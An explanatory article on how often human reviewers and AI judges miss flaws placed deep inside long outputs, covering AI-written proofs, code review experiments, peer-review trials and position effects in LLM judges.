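# Finding flaws deep inside long AI outputs

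## What a deep flaw is and how detection is measured

Language models now write mathematical proofs, software changes, research reports and plans that are dozens of pages long. A person or another program has to check such an output before anyone relies on it, because one wrong step far into the text can spoil the whole. Researchers study which flaws reviewers find or miss, and whether a flaw's position in the text affects how likely they are to find it.

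A proof from the First Proof benchmark, in which mathematicians set AI systems unpublished research problems, shows how hard a deep flaw can be to find. One problem in the mid-2026 round was to determine whether a heat equation disturbed by random noise can have more than one invariant measure, a long-run statistical state that the dynamics leave unchanged. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro returned what it presented as a complete proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural approach as proving first that an invariant measure exists and then that there is only one. The model proved existence correctly. For uniqueness, it cited a published result as holding "everywhere" when the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set to which the known measure assigns probability zero. The proof therefore fails, because a second measure could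 assign all its probability to that set. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors remarked that the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

Experts are at risk too. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at an earlier round of the same benchmark. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) records that the company at first thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, then changed its mind after the official commentary and outside analysis. Systems have improved since. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and that ProofCouncil, an academic system built on Astra, solved nine.

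The volume of material has also grown. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems, one of them 199 pages long. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the results had complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Somebody has to read the proofs of the rest. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for frontier mathematics.

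### Recall, precision and false alarms

A *flaw* is anything in an output that makes it wrong or unsafe to rely on, such as a bug, an invalid step, a false claim, or an action in a plan that cannot work. A *deep flaw* is one that a reader reaches only after much other material, usually in the middle or last part of a long output. A *reviewer* is the person or system that checks the output, and a *judge* is a language model used as a reviewer.

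A reviewer's *recall* is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer finds. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's objections that point to real flaws. An objection to something sound is a *false alarm*. Neither measure alone shows that a reviewer is useful, because a reviewer can get perfect recall by objecting to every line, or perfect precision by raising only one safe objection.

A reviewer can have perfect precision and still miss half of the flawed outputs, as a small experiment in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) shows. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs, and built a tool to find important claims that the model had asserted without support. The tool searched for phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" and passed each hit to a judge. The judge confirmed five sentences, and all five were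 real flaws, so precision was 100%. But a manual audit had found at least one such flaw in every proof, and the five sentences came from only four of the eight, so recall was 50%. Precision here counts sentences while recall counts proofs, and eight proofs is a very small sample.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because it only requires rechecking what the reviewer flagged. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts checked all 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong and confirmed 26, a precision of 90%. In the three false alarms, the judge had compared the AI's proof with a longer human one and mistaken an omitted case for a gap. Recall depends on flaws that nobody has noticed yet. The experts also read proofs that the judge had passed as sound but different in approach, but only a random sample of 18 out of 371.

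Testers can put flaws into an output on purpose, so that they know how many there are and where. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes such a test on scientific papers, with 45 altered copies and 15 clean ones in each of two fields. The test measures recall on the altered copies and false alarms on the clean ones. Someone still has to decide whether a vaguely worded objection counts as finding the flaw. The study used a panel of three models, which agreed unanimously in the first round on 93.5% of 4,084 cases. Disagreement in the few remaining cases means that recall always includes some error from matching objections to flaws, as well as from the review itself.

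Precision also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of flawed passages and objects to 5% of sound ones. If one passage in ten is flawed, then out of 1,000 passages the reviewer raises 60 real objections and 45 false alarms, a precision of 57%. If one passage in a hundred is flawed, the same reviewer raises 6 real objections and about 50 false alarms, and precision drops to 11%. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, their reviewers' precision will fall unless the false alarm rate falls too. People who read mostly false alarms may well stop reading them closely.

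### Position, length and type

A reviewer can miss a flaw on page 40 for at least three reasons: the flaw comes late in the text (*position*), the text is long, so every page gets less attention (*length*), or the flaw is of a kind that is hard to see anywhere (*type*). Raw counts of missed flaws don't separate these causes. A *position effect* is a change in recall caused by where a flaw appears, with length and type held fixed. A *length effect* is a change in recall caused by how long the whole output is.

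The effect of an output's length can easily be mistaken for the effect of a flaw's position, because only long outputs have late pages. Suppose 100 reports of 10 pages and 100 reports of 40 pages each contain one flaw, placed at random, and a reviewer finds 80% of the flaws in the short reports and 50% in the long ones, regardless of position. Pages 1 to 10 contain all 100 flaws from the short reports and about 25 from the long ones, so recall on those pages is 74%. Only the long reports have pages 11 to 40, so recall there is 50%. A chart of recall by page number would show a steep decline even though position had no effect.

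Dividing the position by the length helps. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on reasoning in small language models, measures the place of the first error as

PFE = t / T

where t is the number of the first wrong step and T is the total number of steps. An error at step 8 of 10 and an error at step 80 of 100 both score 0.8. This makes outputs of different lengths comparable, but it also hides something, since a reader of the second output has gone through 79 steps before the error and a reader of the first only 7. If attention fades with the amount already read, the raw count t is the better measure. If reviewers skim the closing part of anything, long or short, the ratio is. A careful study would report both.

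A flaw's type is harder to separate from its position, because some types occur mostly in certain places. *ARCHER* counts a premature final answer as an error, for example, and that can hardly occur at the start. In the proofs that Abouzaid and colleagues collected, referees repeatedly noted that the AI systems wrote out routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. One mostly clear submission covered easy material at length, then gave only a vague paragraph where the main justification belonged. In another, the referees found no mathematical error until the end, where the argument closed with an unsupported claim. A third submission, however, stated two false inequalities on its first page. A reviewer who catches false inequalities but overlooks missing justifications will seem worse at checking endings, when the real weakness may be in noticing what is absent.

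Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's tool shows how a flaw's type affects detection, largely apart from its position, because the tool's phrase search covers every sentence of a proof equally thoroughly. All four proofs that it missed had flaws without telltale phrases. In some, the model had applied a real theorem where its conditions do not hold. The error in the heat-equation proof is similar. It quotes a real result in too strong a form, and a search for "well-known" would not find it either.

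Late material also usually depends on more of what came before. A reader can check step 2 of a proof against step 1, but step 60 may rest on a definition from step 4, a bound from step 31 and an assumption that the writer dropped in between. This dependence is one plausible reason why a true position effect might exist, but it also makes the effect hard to isolate, because a flaw planted late often takes more context to recognise than one planted early. The cleanest comparison moves the same self-contained flaw to different places in the same document. The evidence on position is mixed. Some studies find recall worst at the end, some find it worst in the middle, and some find that the end is the best-checked part.

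### Flaws between passages and flaws down a chain

A *cross-segment flaw* is visible only when someone compares two distant parts of the output, unlike the flaws described so far, which a reviewer could find by reading one passage closely. A *segment* is a part that a reviewer checks on its own. For example, a report may give the same budget as 3.4 million on page 3 and 4.3 million on page 28, though neither page looks wrong on its own.

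Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe a subtler case in mathematics, an AI proof about smoothing a surface with corners. The model showed that the surface can be smoothed near each corner, and used a separate transformation to bring each neighbourhood into a standard form. Each of these local steps is right, but the proof fails because the model never checked that the transformations agree where the neighbourhoods overlap. The number of pairs of segments to compare grows much faster than the text. Ten segments form 45 pairs and 40 form 780, so a reviewer who reads every segment carefully may still make very few of the comparisons that matter.

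Counting flaws raises a further question, because one mistake early in a chain of reasoning can make many later steps wrong. If step 3 of 12 contains an arithmetic error and the other nine steps build on it, the output has one flaw or ten, depending on who counts. Benchmarks deal with this in different ways:

- *Report only the first error.* The instruction for the ProcessBench test, which *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces, asks the judge for the earliest paragraph with an error, or −1 if there is none. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asks for the earliest step with an error or an unjustified leap.
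- *Discard what follows.* *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) cuts each chain after its first wrong step, on the ground that a correct calculation from a wrong number is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.
- *Label the inheritance.* In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a later step that merely restates an earlier error can still count as correct. A step that uses the error to reach a conclusion counts as wrong, and where possible it takes its error type from the original mistake.

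Someone repairing the output usually needs to find the first error, which is harder than labelling steps as right or wrong. The best model in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on AI agents that use tools, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the first figure averages over many steps and the second requires identifying one exact step.

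First-error scoring ignores any second, independent mistake further on, so a test built this way cannot show whether reviewers would have caught it. False alarms can also make later errors look harder to recognise than they are. Suppose a judge reports the first step it objects to, recognises a real error with probability r, and objects to each sound step with probability f, independently. If the error is at step t, the judge names the right step with probability r(1 − f)^(t−1). With r = 0.8 and f = 0.02, that is 74% for an error at step 5 and 30% for an error at step 50. The judge is equally able to recognise the error at both steps, but by step 50 it has had 49 chances to stop too early.

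### A different "position bias"

Research on judges already uses "position bias" to mean something else. When a judge compares two answers, it may favour the one it sees first or the one it sees last. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges by showing each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and checking whether the same answer won. The bias varied a good deal between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on how far apart the answers were in quality and only weakly on length.

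These results don't show how well a judge finds deep flaws. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't move the flaws within either one, so a judge could pick the same winner in both orders every time and still miss every flaw in the last third of each answer. Similarly, the weak influence of length is on how judges choose between answers, not on what share of the flaws they find in a long one.

### Why an average hides the end

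Suppose a report has one flaw in each third, and a reviewer's recall is 0.7 in the first third, 0.6 in the second and 0.4 in the last. The average is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.57, so the reviewer seems to catch somewhat more than half of the flaws.

If the three chances are independent, the reviewer catches all three flaws with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168, or about 17% of the time. The other 83% of reports still contain at least one flaw after review. The reviewer misses the flaw in the last third 60% of the time, and if the report's recommendation rests on that part, this is the figure that should matter to its user. The reviewer misses all three flaws only 7% of the time (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072), so the author nearly always receives at least one valid objection, corrects the flaw, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the review has worked.

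Real reviews may violate the independence assumption, since a reviewer who is careful on one page is probably careful on the next. But even if the detections overlap as much as possible, the reviewer catches all three flaws at most 40% of the time, because that is the detection rate in the last third. The average also depends on where the flaws are. The same reviewer scores 0.62 if 60% of the flaws fall in the first third and 20% in each of the others, but 0.50 if 60% fall in the last third.

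## Where human reviewers miss flaws in code, text and proofs

Most of the evidence on how people miss flaws deep inside long work comes from software. A programmer who wants to change a shared project usually submits a *pull request*, a set of edits to one or more files, which colleagues comment on before someone merges it. GitHub and similar tools list the changed files in alphabetical order and keep every comment, so researchers can compare how much attention files get at different places in the list. Nobody keeps comparable records of people reading reports or proofs.

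### Later files attract fewer comments

Code reviewers tend to go through files in the order the tool lists them. Bacchelli (2022) reported in a talk that when his group logged reviewers' behaviour at one company, more than half of the reviews began with the first file, and almost 40% of the moves between files went to the next file on the list.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 of them, about 12%, had any review comments from a person. Among pull requests with up to ten files, later files received fewer comments. The rank correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.20, where 0 means no relation and −1 means comments always decrease with position.

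Other factors could produce that pattern. Test files, for example, attract fewer comments and often come late in the alphabet. The researchers therefore fitted a model that held constant the lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test. They also divided each file's position by the number of files in the pull request, much as *ARCHER* does with reasoning steps. The decline remained. It also remained, with a correlation of −0.15, when they counted only comments on the first version the programmer submitted.

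A reanalysis of the same data, Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), estimates that each successive file gets about 16% fewer comments than the one before. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first. The number of people commenting mattered far more, since each additional commenter multiplied the comments by 2.4. The model explained 36% of the variation, and the blog's author calls the model a rough guide.

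The pattern also appears in commercial software, though more weakly. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by their employer, JetBrains. The correlation was −0.12. In 235 reviews, a file that the programmer had changed early received its first comment only in a later round, and such files tended to be lower in the list. But those reviews were larger, averaging 21 files against 15 overall, so their length may explain the delay.

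The number of comments a reviewer leaves is a weak measure of the share of flaws they find, however. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from 32 industrial and student reviews, and found that 75% made the code harder to understand or change without affecting the software's visible behavior. A reviewer could therefore leave fewer comments in later files because they stopped remarking on variable names, and still catch every bug.

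### Moving a bug from the first file to the last

To measure recall directly, Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment with planted flaws. They wrote a change to five short Java files, roughly 250 lines altogether, and planted a different bug in each of two files:

- *The corner case.* The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4.
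- *The missing break.* A list of shipping rates lacked the command that ends the entry for the United Kingdom, so the program ran on into the next entry and doubled the cost for British customers.

The 106 participants reviewed the change online without knowing that it contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly assigned 56 of them to a version with the corner case in the first file and the missing break in the last, and the other 50 to a version with the two files in the opposite order. The files were almost equal in length, and the researchers renamed them to keep the list alphabetical in both versions, so the study is close to an ideal test of a position effect.

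When the corner case was in the first file, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 when it was in the last file (36%). A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred such experiments. The gap was smaller for the missing break, which 26 of 50 people found in the first file (52%) and 24 of 56 found in the last (43%). That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

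People often misquote the corner case result. The paper reports that the *odds* of finding the bug (the number of reviewers who found it divided by the number who did not) were 64% lower when it was in the last file. The share who found it fell by about two fifths. In his talk, Bacchelli described reviewers who saw the bug in the first file as 175% more likely to find it, and *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that bugs in the first file are 64% more likely to be detected. The counts show that reviewers were 69% more likely to find the bug when it was in the first file, and only for the corner case.

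Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters for the corner case and not for the missing break because the corner case takes more mental effort to find. The reviewer has to read the documentation and compare it with the code, whereas an experienced programmer can recognise a missing break as a broken pattern without understanding what the code is for. One participant who found the missing break had made the same mistake before and was used to checking for it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish that position affects detection of the two bugs differently. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true gap for the missing break anywhere between 10 percentage points in favour of the last file and 28 in favour of the first, a range that includes the 25-point gap found for the corner case.

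Across both bugs, participants found 57% of those placed in the first file and 40% of those placed in the last. Shape of Code estimates that moving a bug to the front helped about as much as three years of Java experience, but that position and experience together explain almost none of the variation in who found what. Even a drop from 61% to 36% accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether a reader found a bug, because so much depends on the individual reader and on luck. A gap of that size would still mean many missed bugs for a team that reviews thousands of changes.

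Most participants did not notice the effect. After seeing the answers, 73% disagreed that position had influenced whether they found the corner case, and 76% said the same of the missing break. Asking reviewers whether they read the end as carefully as the beginning is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

The experiment's main limitation is its scale, since five files of about 50 lines are a small task compared with a 60-page report. It also had no flaws in the middle, so it can't show whether recall falls steadily or only at the end.

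### Showing the tests first

An earlier experiment moved a larger block of material, the *tests*. These are short programs that check whether the main (or *production*) code works, and review tools usually list them after the code they check. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues asked 92 participants, most of them professional developers, to review changes to a small open-source game. One group saw the tests first, one saw the production code first, and one saw only the production code. The first two groups had to click a button to see the other part. The changes contained bugs and *maintainability issues*, such as a misleading name or wrong documentation, which leave the program working but make it harder to change safely.

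Reviewers who saw the tests first found 40% of the bugs in the tests, against 17% for those who saw the production code first. They found slightly fewer of the bugs in the production code, 28% against 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found fewer of the maintainability issues in the production code, 8% against 21%, and that difference was statistically significant.

The table compares the two experiments. For the test-order experiment, "shown first" means the part containing the flaw came before the other part.

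| Experiment | Planted flaw | Recall when shown first | Recall when shown last | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues | Corner case | 61% | 36% | Yes |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing break | 52% | 43% | No |
| Spadini and colleagues | Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | Yes |
| Spadini and colleagues | Bugs in production code | 33% | 28% | No |
| Spadini and colleagues | Maintainability issues in production code | 21% | 8% | Yes |
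| Spadini and colleagues | Maintainability issues in tests | 18% | 13% | No |

In all six comparisons, reviewers found flaws more often in the material that came first. These results are not independent, because the same people looked for several flaws, but neither experiment suggests that people check the end of a code change best. The size of the effect varies widely with the type of flaw.

### Small differences in project histories

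If reviewers miss more bugs in later files, those files should need more repairs afterwards. Rahman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a bug as having escaped review if the next pull request that changed the file included a bug fix to it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had an escaped bug, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. These shares are high partly because the sample includes only files that were edited again, and partly because the researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in programmers' notes.

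The association is real but very weak. Files with an escaped bug had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. The association is also hard to separate from pull request size, because only the largest pull requests have a thirtieth file. Files in pull requests of more than 20 files had a rate above 59%, which could account for part of the rise. Pull requests with two or three files had rates above 60%, which raises the figure for the first few positions and hides some of any true increase. Alphabetical order also isn't random, since files with similar names often do similar jobs. The study can't show that position caused anything, and its authors claim only an association.

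It does give clearer evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each file as a change grows. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. Files that reviewers had commented on were also slightly more likely to need a bug fix later, so a comment was not a sign that a file was safe. Reviewers may sense which files are risky without finding what is wrong with them.

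### How much, and how fast

The best-known advice on the length of a code review comes from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. In 2005 and 2006, 50 programmers at Cisco used its tool to carry out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code, and SmartBear analysed the results. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. SmartBear's founder told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that the reviews involved no meetings or printouts, which makes them closer to modern practice than the formal inspections in older studies.

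The evidence for these limits is weaker than their popularity suggests. The study measured *defect density*, the number of defects found per thousand lines, and saw it drop sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. Nobody knew how many defects were present, so density could have fallen even if reviewers found the same share of them. A 2,000-line change that mostly renames things may contain fewer defects per line than a 100-line change to a difficult algorithm. Conley, a programmer who summarised the full study on his blog, notes that its analysts did not fully trust the defect records in the tool and took their counts from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. The one-hour limit comes largely from arithmetic. If nobody should review more than 400 lines, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, then an hour is enough.

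*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) comes closer to measuring recall. It uses records from programmers trained to review their own work and log the defects they find at every later stage. The later finds show what the review missed, except for defects that nobody ever found. In two sets of 371 and 246 programs, reading speed affected the share of defects removed, even after the analysis allowed for differences in the programmers' ability. Programmers who read 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs, so they missed a third to a half even though the programs were short and their own.

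Reading speed was less consistently linked to the number of defects found in NASA's inspections, in which a team reads a document and then discusses it in a meeting. In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, written for NASA, Shull and Seaman (2008) compared inspections that kept to the agency's recommended number of pages per hour with those that did not. Before 1995, inspections that kept to the recommended rate found 15.6 defects on average, and the others found 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

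The classic advice is to end an inspection meeting after two hours, but in the same report, reviewers found more than three times as many defects on average in meetings that ran longer (23.6 against 7.1). This doesn't show that people stay sharp in the third hour, because only 36 meetings ran over the limit, some may have been several shorter sessions added together, and a document full of defects takes longer to discuss. Still, the data don't support a fixed cut-off after which reviewers stop finding defects.

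In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the programmer had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those cases. According to AgileConnection, writing the notes may have led programmers to find their own mistakes first, or the notes may have led reviewers to check the code only against what the notes said. After reading 300 such reviews, the analysts favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the code. It may not apply to AI-written work, which often comes with its own explanation, because a model can write a fluent explanation of code without rechecking it.

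### People reviewing AI-written code

Human reviewers may miss flaws in AI-written code because they never read it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) compared pull requests written by AI and by people in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and other AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. People who took part often gave instructions to an agent instead of assessing the code themselves. Human-written pull requests were more likely to be reviewed only by people.

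*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the pull requests that introduced them. Merged pull requests by AI agents introduced bugs less often than human ones in every period it examined, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. Both groups had already passed whatever checks the projects applied, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people review AI-written code. The count also includes only bugs that somebody has found and fixed.

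Starting from an AI-written review may shift human reviewers' attention without helping them find more of the serious flaws. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes an earlier experiment in which expert developers who worked with such reviews reported more minor issues but did not find more of the serious ones or save any time. The study's own data suggest that people and machines find some of the same bugs hard to catch. The best AI reviewer tested caught 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before a merge, but only 64% of those that people had noticed afterwards.

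### Reports and scientific papers

Many experiments on prose vary the reader's relation to the text or the kind of error, but few vary the error's position. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, found that students caught fewer errors in essays they had written themselves than in essays by others. Even careful readers can miss errors of meaning. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many answered "two" although they knew that the story is about Noah. A well-written AI report is likely to contain more errors of meaning than misspellings, since a wrong name or figure still fits its sentence.

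The closest parallel to reviewing a long AI report is peer review, in which experts assess a scientific paper before a journal publishes it. Two trials at the *British Medical Journal* sent reviewers papers with planted weaknesses. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) reports that the 221 reviewers who replied mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses planted in one paper, and 16% mentioned none. *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that recruited 607 reviewers and planted nine major errors in each of three papers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training made little difference to how many they found in the next two.

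Recall of 25% to 30% is close to what Spadini and colleagues saw for bugs in production code. It may understate what the reviewers noticed, because an editor wants to know whether to publish, and a reviewer who finds one fatal problem has little reason to list eight more. But many reviewers missed even the worst errors. In the 2008 trial, the error reviewers reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which undermines the whole comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

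Neither trial moved an error from one part of a paper to another, so neither measured whether position affects detection. Comparing detection rates between sections would not help much either, because the kind of error also changes with the section. For example, a faulty assignment of patients appears in the methods and an overstated conclusion at the end.

Human reviewers can miss a flaw because they never read the part that contains it. Many scientific papers rest on computer code that their authors publish separately. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and several were struck that AI reviewers had opened this code and found errors in it. One expert wrote that a human reviewer would not have done so, although the error, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. Another thought an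 AI reviewer seemed right that a check was missing, but could not rule out that it was somewhere in the code the expert had not read. These are individual remarks and do not establish a detection rate.

### Proofs

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between lines more often, which is consistent with looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. Readers need to check the links between lines to find a missing justification. This is harder when the two lines are 30 pages apart, but the proofs in the experiment were too short to show what happens then.

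Recall on proofs is also hard to measure because experts disagree about what counts as a flaw. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof, and the mathematicians were substantially divided. Those who accepted the argument usually still did after seeing the objection others had raised. Some of the apparent misses in this study were disagreements about how much a proof may leave out.

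In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the error. Kempe's argument takes regions case by case, by number of neighbours, and fails in the last case, a region with five. That case is also the hardest, so it is unclear whether readers missed the error because it came late or because the step was hard.

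### Why people miss late flaws

Reviewers themselves tend to blame fatigue. One developer told Spadini and colleagues that "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get". Long reviews may well have this effect, but the experiments show that reviewers can be worse at finding later flaws even in short reviews. Reviews in the test-order experiment took about seven minutes on average, and Fregnan and colleagues' task was also short, with five files. If attention was fading, it faded within minutes, so hourly breaks would not solve the problem. Psychologists call this tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence *attention decrement*.

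A shortage of time can't explain the results in any simple way either, because participants in both experiments chose when to stop reviewing. They may have decided too soon that they had done enough. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, the first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average, and the last for 6.1. The difference could equally reflect skimming near the end or fading attention. Some of the extra time on the first file may also have gone into getting oriented rather than checking the code. Participants in that experiment who spent longer on the whole review were no more likely to find either bug, but in the test-order experiment, people who reviewed for longer found more of the bugs in tests.

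Reading order also matters because early material affects how well reviewers understand what follows. Reviewers surveyed for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) described making comments that later files showed to be irrelevant, and losing track while looking for an important change that came at the end. A better order may therefore help even when reviewers aren't tired. In a trial described in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), 29 expert reviewers wrote 23% more comments when a tool rearranged the files to put likely problems first. Context probably had little effect in the five-file experiment, though, because the researchers minimized links between distant files. Long reports and proofs have many such links, so position could have a larger effect there, but no experiment described here has tested that.

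The remaining explanation is that reviewers believe late parts matter less. The test-order experiment gives the best evidence for it. Reviewers found fewer test bugs when the tests came second, but putting production code second hardly reduced the share of its bugs they found. Those who saw the tests first still found 28% of the production bugs, the same share as those who had no tests to read. If declining attention were the only cause, both kinds of bug should have been affected equally. It seems that reviewers look for bugs in production code wherever it appears, but look hard at tests only when the tests come first. Many developers told the researchers that they consider tests less important. Yet *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini et al., 2018) found no relationship between whether a file was a test and how likely it was to have defects.

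This explanation is incomplete, because reviewers found fewer maintainability issues in the production code when it came second. The importance of the content also can't explain the corner case result, since Fregnan and colleagues swapped two ordinary production files and recall still fell. Their participants may have assumed that a file at the bottom of the list mattered less, or they may have been paying less attention by the time they reached it. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the reading order independently of the order in which the files are listed.

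## Where automated judges miss flaws

Automated judges miss many flaws, even though they don't get tired and usually receive the whole text. Three experiments have examined whether a flaw's position affects whether judges catch it, and their results disagree. In the first, one judge did worst on flaws in the middle of a text, while another did best on those near the end. In the second, six models all did worse towards the end. In the third, most models, but not all, did worst in the middle. Most of the models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact scores are out of date.

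### Middle or end

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of *reward models*, which are judges that score answers so developers can use the scores to train other models. A *generative judge* is an ordinary language model that writes out its verdict. A *classifier* is a language model modified to produce only a number.

The researchers took 100 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 answer each at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. (A *token* is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words.) They made two copies of each answer. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase in one, and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same place in the other. The judge had to prefer the copy without the error. Because both copies had an insertion, the judge could not succeed just by noticing that a sentence fitted badly. Each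 answer had one insertion point for every 1,000 tokens, so each instruction gave 36 pairs (1 + 2 + … + 8) for each kind of error. Across 100 instructions and two kinds of error, that made 7,200 pairs.

The generative judge, GPT-4o, was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally less accurate on longer ones. It did worse on errors in the middle of an answer than on those at the beginning or end. The classifier, an 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork, handled long answers well but did best on errors near the end.

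This is close to an ideal test of position, but it included only one judge of each kind, so the contrast may be between these two models and not between generative judges and classifiers in general. The accuracy scores are also higher than recall would be. A judge that notices nothing still picks the sound copy half the time. If it notices the error with probability d and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is

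a = d + (1 − d) / 2, so d = 2a − 1

Suppose a judge is shown two copies of a report, only one of which contains an error, and has to pick the flawed one. If it guesses whenever it doesn't notice the error, an accuracy of 75% would mean that it noticed only half of the errors. The judge can also look for the place where the copies differ, which someone checking a single report can't do.

Experiments on software gave a different pattern. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, whole files of code. They asked whether any line contained a particular kind of *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The study covered three kinds:

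- *Cross-site scripting* lets an attacker run code in another user's browser.
- *SQL injection* lets an attacker alter a query to a database.
- *Path traversal* lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder.

When models had to copy out the faulty line from 794 real files with known vulnerabilities, recall ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the model and the kind of vulnerability. Recall was lower for vulnerabilities deeper in a file and for those in larger files, but in real files, deeper vulnerabilities also tend to be in larger files.

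To separate them, the researchers took 15 vulnerabilities, five of each kind, and put each one, with its surrounding code, into a block of about 500 characters. They placed each block at different positions in files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, filling the remaining space with other code from the same file or project. This gave 530 combinations for each kind of vulnerability, and every model reviewed all of them five times. In the largest files, the models mostly found vulnerabilities near the beginning and missed those near the end. The effect's strength varied with the model and the kind of vulnerability.

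Sovrano and colleagues conclude that a flaw's position matters more than file size, because detection fell more steeply with position. However, they estimated the two effects separately and measured position in characters from the start of the file. Only the largest files contain the deepest positions, so the slope for position includes some of the effect of length. The pattern within the 25,000-character files is better evidence of position's effect, since those files are all the same length.

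The answer format may also explain part of the decline. The prompt was to check for any faulty line, but the answer template had room for only one, and a wrong line counted as a miss. As with first-error scoring, a model that reported the first suspicious line it came to would seem worse at finding late flaws than it was. Consistent with this, the models' wrong answers were spread fairly evenly across files of the two smaller sizes but clustered near the beginning in the two larger sizes.

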